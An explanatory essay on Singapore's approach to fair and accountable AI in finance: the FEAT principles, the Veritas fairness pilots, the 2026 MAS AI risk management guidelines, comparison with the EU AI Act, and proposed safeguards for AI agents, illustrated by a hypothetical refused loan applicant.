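HSBC's study with Gradient Institute and Firemark Labs examined a simulated system that chose which customers should receive marketing for an unsecured personal loan. Foreign nationals had a lower approval rate in the historical data, so a system trained on those data might disadvantage them further. Jamieson and Lai report that leaving nationality out of the model would have raised the rejection rate for foreign nationals. The team therefore judged that using nationality was justified, and adjusted the threshold for foreign nationals to offset the bias.

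The same study also counted harm from getting a loan. McCalman explains that if marketing causes someone to take out a loan, the system bears some responsibility for what happens next. The team measured how much the marketing raised the default rate above that of "walk in" customers, who came to the bank unprompted. They did this both overall and for groups at particular risk.

UOB and Element AI's credit-scoring study has drawn less comment. McCalman and the two lawyers concentrate on marketing and give no figures from the credit study. Standard Chartered, HSBC and Truera tested the transparency method on credit scoring in the second round of work. But the public discussion contains no finding that a named bank's real credit model treated one group worse than another, or that a bank changed a model as a result.

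The later cases moved closer to commercial use. Google applied the methods to the system that detects fraudulent payments on Google Pay in India, and compared its own AI principles and processes with them. Fraud detection can hurt honest customers by blocking their payments, so a fairness test would compare how often the system wrongly blocks payments from different groups. The reinsurer Swiss Re assessed the transparency of a model used in insurance underwriting, and reported that transparency could benefit customers as well as insurers. The MAS release carried by LiquidityFinder includes no error rates for either system.

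Seven institutions took part in the pilots: BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Singlife, Standard Chartered and UOB. According to the release, their main lessons were that institutions need a consistent framework across countries, governance that matches the risk of each use, and training. These are sensible lessons about running a compliance programme, but they don't show whether any customer got a fairer decision.

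### Doubts about the evidence

Jamieson and Lai wondered in 2021 how the fairness principles would fare outside simulations. McCalman gave a reasonable explanation for using artificial data. A full assessment reveals a bank's objectives, customer profile and model performance, which are valuable to competitors and may fall under privacy law. The team published studies on synthetic and open data, while banks in the group assessed their own similar systems. Those assessments probably made the method more practical, but outsiders can learn little from them because the banks kept the results private.

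A related worry about self-assessment is that the bank chooses the objective, the measure and the evidence. McCalman replies that an expert can judge whether a system meets its stated objective, and that customers, regulators and ethics panels can dispute the objective itself if the bank shares parts of the assessment. This depends on the bank sharing them. In Li's slides, the firm writes a self-assessment report and collects feedback from internal stakeholders before it reports externally, so the "independent" assessor may be a colleague from another department. That is ordinary practice in banking, where internal validation teams or the supervisor typically check credit models, according to *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022). A colleague can assess a system rigorously, but the public has no way to tell whether that happened.

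*Verifiable Fairness* describes a working prototype that lets anyone verify a firm's fairness calculation without seeing its model or its customers' data. The firm posts encrypted information on a public "fairness board". Such a system could confirm that the invented bank's true positive rates were 90 and 80 per cent, but people would still have to decide whether the difference was acceptable.

Veritas is also hard to apply to traits, such as ethnicity, that a bank has never recorded. HSBC's study partly addresses this by giving banks a reason to keep and use a sensitive attribute. A bank could also ask a sample of customers to volunteer the information for testing only. Guessing ethnicity from names is cheaper, but wrong guesses would mix the groups and tend to make a real gap look smaller.

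The methods also predate the spread of generative AI in banks. The toolkit compares a prediction with a known outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, but a chatbot that discusses loans with customers produces text with no single correct version. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) warns that general-purpose fairness benchmarks often miss real-world disparities. MAS and its partners have dealt with generative AI separately, through Project MindForge, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge* describes as driven by the Veritas initiative. The toolkit can still test a conventional scoring model like the one that refused the caterer.

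### The toolkit since 2023

The original software package has had no new release since version 2.0.2 on 26 April 2023, according to piwheels' *veritastool* (2021), a listing of Python packages. The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains Singapore's general toolkit for testing AI, worked with MAS and the testing company Resaro on a successor that turns Veritas into a plug-in for that toolkit. They launched it at an event some time after February 2025, where Resaro showed that set-up, which used to take 15 minutes, now took under two, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond*.

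Firms can convert their old results to the new format. The update seems to have changed the packaging more than the tests, since the successor's PyPI page has the same main functions and the same credit-scoring example, including the threshold of 80.

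## Whether voluntary principles are enough

Banks could choose whether to follow FEAT and whether to use Veritas. Supporters think this voluntary approach works better than a rulebook would. Critics think that firms left to judge themselves will do too little, so a supervisor or a law must set duties. Since 2025 Singapore has moved some way towards the critics' position, but it has not introduced binding rules.

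### Principles or duties

Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister and the chairman of MAS, has said that a principles-based approach helps firms manage risk proportionately as AI evolves, according to Fintech News Singapore. A rule written in 2018 for credit-scoring models would probably not have covered the chatbots that banks adopted a few years later, while FEAT's principle on bought-in models can cover both. Firms may also share more with a regulator that won't punish them for what they disclose. Veritas, for example, depended on banks to provide staff and problems to work on.

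Cost matters too, especially for small firms. Suppose a full fairness assessment costs S$50,000. A bank that makes 200,000 loans a year with the model pays 25 cents a loan. A start-up that makes 500 pays S$100 a loan, which could rule out very small loans, the kind Mohanty wants lenders to make.

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, where doctors have a duty to put patients first, follow long-established professional norms, have tested ways of turning principles into practice, and can be punished by courts and professional bodies. He argued that AI developers lack these supports, so agreement on principles is a poor guide to how they will behave.

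Banks also have a financial reason to do less. In the invented example of two groups of borrowers, approving creditworthy people in both groups at the same rate cost the bank $28,000. A bank that writes its own definition of "justified" will be tempted to choose one that avoids this cost. If it accepts the cost, it may be at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't. A duty on every lender would remove that disadvantage.

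The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because whether a text is binding does not determine how precise it is. A voluntary industry code could cap the gap in refusal rates at five percentage points, while a law could simply tell banks to be fair. If Singapore's parliament enacted FEAT word for word, the caterer could perhaps challenge the refused loan in court, but the judge would still have to work out what "justified" means.

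### The European alternative

The European Union has imposed legal duties through its AI Act of 2024, which classes AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The bank must assign competent staff to oversee the system and, before using it, assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

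The caterer would be better off under the Act. The bank would have to tell the caterer that it had used a high-risk AI system in the decision, and a general paragraph on its website would not be enough. The caterer could then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the Act gives nobody a right to the loan, and it does not state how large a gap between age groups is too large. European banks have to decide that for themselves nearly as much as Singaporean banks do.

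Law is also slow to take effect. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement. The European Parliament and the member states have since backed 2 December 2027. On that timetable, the first part of Singapore's new guidelines will take effect eight weeks before the European duties, although Singapore began drafting years later.

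### What firms did voluntarily

There is little public evidence of how well firms applied FEAT. In 2022 MAS published an information paper on how selected institutions were applying the fairness principles to machine learning. It described practices that others could learn from, but gave no refusal or error rates for named banks. The paper can show that banks had set up fairness procedures, but not that the procedures made decisions fairer.

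MAS later reviewed how banks managed the risks of their AI models and published a second paper in December 2024. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* lists some of the paper's good practices, including independent validation or peer review before a bank deploys a system, checks that it behaves as intended, and monitoring afterwards. Much of this resembles FEAT's principles 3 and 4, which were then six years old. Some banks had evidently adopted such practices without being forced to. But MAS still encouraged all institutions to consult them and was already considering supervisory guidance for every firm, which suggests it did not expect encouragement alone to be enough.

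Meanwhile, Project MindForge applied the cooperative method to generative AI. Its first phase ended in November 2023 with a risk framework. The second brought in insurers and capital-markets companies as well as banks, and MAS published the resulting AI Risk Management Toolkit on 20 March 2026. The consortium behind it has 24 members, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

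The main part of the toolkit is a handbook with 17 themed recommendations, called "considerations", each with practices a firm can adapt. *From principles to practice*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the handbook expressly builds on FEAT and covers conventional AI, generative AI and AI agents. The handbook starts with oversight and risk management, then follows the life of a single system, and ends with the skills and infrastructure a firm needs. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the case studies come from participating institutions.

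The toolkit is useful to a firm that accepts FEAT but doesn't know where to start. It is also the best argument for the cooperative method, because a regulator working alone would have struggled to write such a practical guide. But a firm can ignore it, and a bank supplying a case study about itself is unlikely to say much about customers it treated badly.

### The AI Risk Management Guidelines

MAS proposed its AI Risk Management Guidelines on 13 November 2025. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) describes them as supervisory expectations for all financial institutions. Mohanty had been at GFTN for nine months by then. The proposal, the toolkit and the final guidelines all came after he left the fintech post, and no known document credits him with any of them. His August 2025 essay called for human oversight,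 as the draft did, but the idea was already common, so the overlap doesn't show that he influenced the draft.

Hogan Lovells attributes the proposal to the wider and more complex use of AI in finance, and to growing risks such as security weaknesses, misuse of personal data and hallucinations (false statements that a generative model outputs as fact). MAS might therefore have wanted guidelines even if every bank had followed FEAT perfectly.

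Under the draft, the board and senior management are responsible for overseeing AI risk. The firm also keeps an inventory of its uses of AI. The inventory matters because a bank cannot review a model that its risk department doesn't know about. FEAT did not require one.

The firm then rates the materiality of each use by three factors. *Impact* is the harm that a failure could do to the firm, its customers and others. *Complexity* depends on the technology, its application and its data. *Reliance* depends on how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee it. This improves on FEAT, which told firms to consider materiality without explaining how to rate it.

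The model that refused the caterer shows how the factors might work. Impact is high because it includes harm to the customer, who may lose a business. Reliance is high because the model refuses people within seconds and no officer looks at the case. Complexity is low if the model is a simple scorecard. On an invented scale of 1 to 3, the model might score 3, 3 and 1. A bank that uses the highest score would rate the model 3, while one that averages the three would get 2.3 and might call that medium. The two banks could then give the same model different levels of testing.

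The controls depend on the rating and apply from a system's first design until the firm retires it. Data should be representative and fit for purpose, and the staff who oversee a system should have the ability and authority to do so. Testing should match the materiality of the use. The firm should also keep records that would let an independent reviewer understand the system and perhaps reproduce its results. Such records would make it harder for a bank to claim without evidence that it had tested a system for bias.

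The MAS guidelines give suppliers more attention than FEAT does. A firm should check how openly a supplier explains its handling of the main risks, and buying a system does not reduce the firm's accountability. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) confirms that the final text keeps firms accountable, including for AI that someone else operates.

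### From draft to final text

Proportionality was the hard part because the draft covered every institution and every form of AI. A payments start-up using a chatbot to draft emails came under the same text as a global bank, although a firm that had not built AI into its business processes could have basic policies instead of the whole framework. But a start-up whose entire business is AI lending would still face the full set of expectations, with few people to meet them. Its applicants need as much protection as a big bank's do, so a firm's size is a poor guide to how much checking its model needs.

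In January 2026, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) replied that it strongly supported the goal of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and financial stability. ICI (2026), which represents the American fund industry, also responded that month. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters called the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but thought its detailed controls would probably require major compliance work. If that is right, many firms had not been managing AI in this way under FEAT. However, law firms sell compliance work, which gives them a reason to predict a lot of it.

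MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026) quotes MAS as saying that respondents had shown "strong support" for a principles-based and risk-proportionate approach. This support is unsurprising, since the approach leaves firms the most discretion. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) also notes that firms may tailor their approach to their own risks.

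The clearest change after the consultation was that firms got more time. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition, according to Linklaters. In the final version, sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, apply from 7 October 2027. Firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet sections 5 and 6, on life-cycle controls and capability. The controls that could affect the caterer's application most directly come last, almost ten years after FEAT, although it makes sense for a firm to list its systems before it tests them.

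The guidelines are not legally binding, unlike MAS notices such as the one it issued on basic cyber security in 2019. Failing to follow a guideline is not an offence and brings no civil penalty. But MAS can take it into account when judging how risky a firm is, and a firm that looks risky can expect closer supervision. Hogan Lovells called the draft "concrete, albeit non-binding" and thought it made checks on AI more likely in routine inspections. A bank that ignores the guidelines would have to defend that choice to the authority that licenses it, which is much more pressure than FEAT brought.

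### What became firmer

The table compares FEAT with the guidelines. Its details come from the draft, and the final text keeps the draft's four areas: oversight, risk management systems, life-cycle controls and capability.

| Subject | FEAT, 2018 | Guidelines | Firmer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and management | An internal authority approves AIDA; the board is kept informed | The board and senior management oversee AI risk and answer for it | Yes |
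| List of systems | None | An inventory of AI uses | Yes, new |
| Materiality | Effort should match what is at stake | Rating by impact, complexity and reliance | Yes, but firms do the rating |
| Bought-in models | The firm is accountable | The firm is accountable and has controls on suppliers | Yes |
| Data and testing | Regular reviews for accuracy and bias | Representative data, testing matched to risk, records for reviewers | Yes |
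| Explanation | Clear explanations to customers on request | The firm decides how much explainability each use needs | Inside the firm, but not as a customer's right |
| Appeal | Channels for enquiries, appeals and reviews | Human oversight of systems | No |

Nearly all the firmer parts concern the relationship between a bank and its supervisor. Neither Hogan Lovells' account of the draft nor the four expectations MAS announced in October includes a new right for customers to an explanation or an appeal. The caterer therefore still depends on FEAT's principles 10 to 14, which remain unenforceable. Human oversight does not replace an appeal, because an employee can monitor a model's overall results without reopening any one person's case.

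Supervision can still help customers in a way that individual rights cannot, because an inspector can ask for thousands of decisions and find a pattern. The caterer sees only one refusal and doesn't know how the bank treats other people over 60. An inspection is probably more useful than a right to complain for dealing with systematic disadvantage, the subject of principle 1. But a customer needs an explanation and an appeal to correct a mistake in a single file, such as somebody else's missed payment. Singapore has strengthened supervision but left explanations and appeals much as they were in 2018.

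### AI agents

AI agents work with little supervision, so a mistake may have consequences before anyone sees it. On 3 July 2026, MAS and industry partners proposed a framework of safeguards for agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). They developed it under BuildFin.ai, an MAS programme that supports responsible AI in finance.

According to the Thai news site PostToday's *สิงค์โปร์ออกแนวทางใช้งาน AI Agent พร้อมมาตรการความปลอดภัย* (2026), the proposal sets standards for checking agents, tracing their actions and raising alerts about risks. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reports that agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before carrying out a task. Firms often use these agents to review documents and write structured assessments.

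Suppose an agent handled the caterer's application, reading the bank statements, writing the assessment and sending the refusal. A check before the last step could hold the refusal for a loan officer to review. A trace of the agent's actions could show whether it had opened the caterer's tax returns, and an alert could warn the bank if refusals of self-employed people suddenly rose. These measures would make an appeal much easier to decide, provided the bank lets the customer's side use the trace.

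The October guidelines already apply to agents, but MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. Stricter measures may come from elsewhere in the government. The day before MAS issued the guidelines, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the country was studying such safeguards as AI systems grow more autonomous, citing Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development.

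Official promotion of AI is moving faster. At the Singapore FinTech Festival on 18 November, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong announced three national AI missions for financial services: preventing financial crime, financing small and medium-sized firms, and making transactions by AI agents safe (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). MAS (2026) and the Future of Finance Institute set out supporting initiatives. Lending to small businesses, the use of AI that Mohanty has pressed for, is now a national aim, almost two years before the guidelines' life-cycle controls are due.
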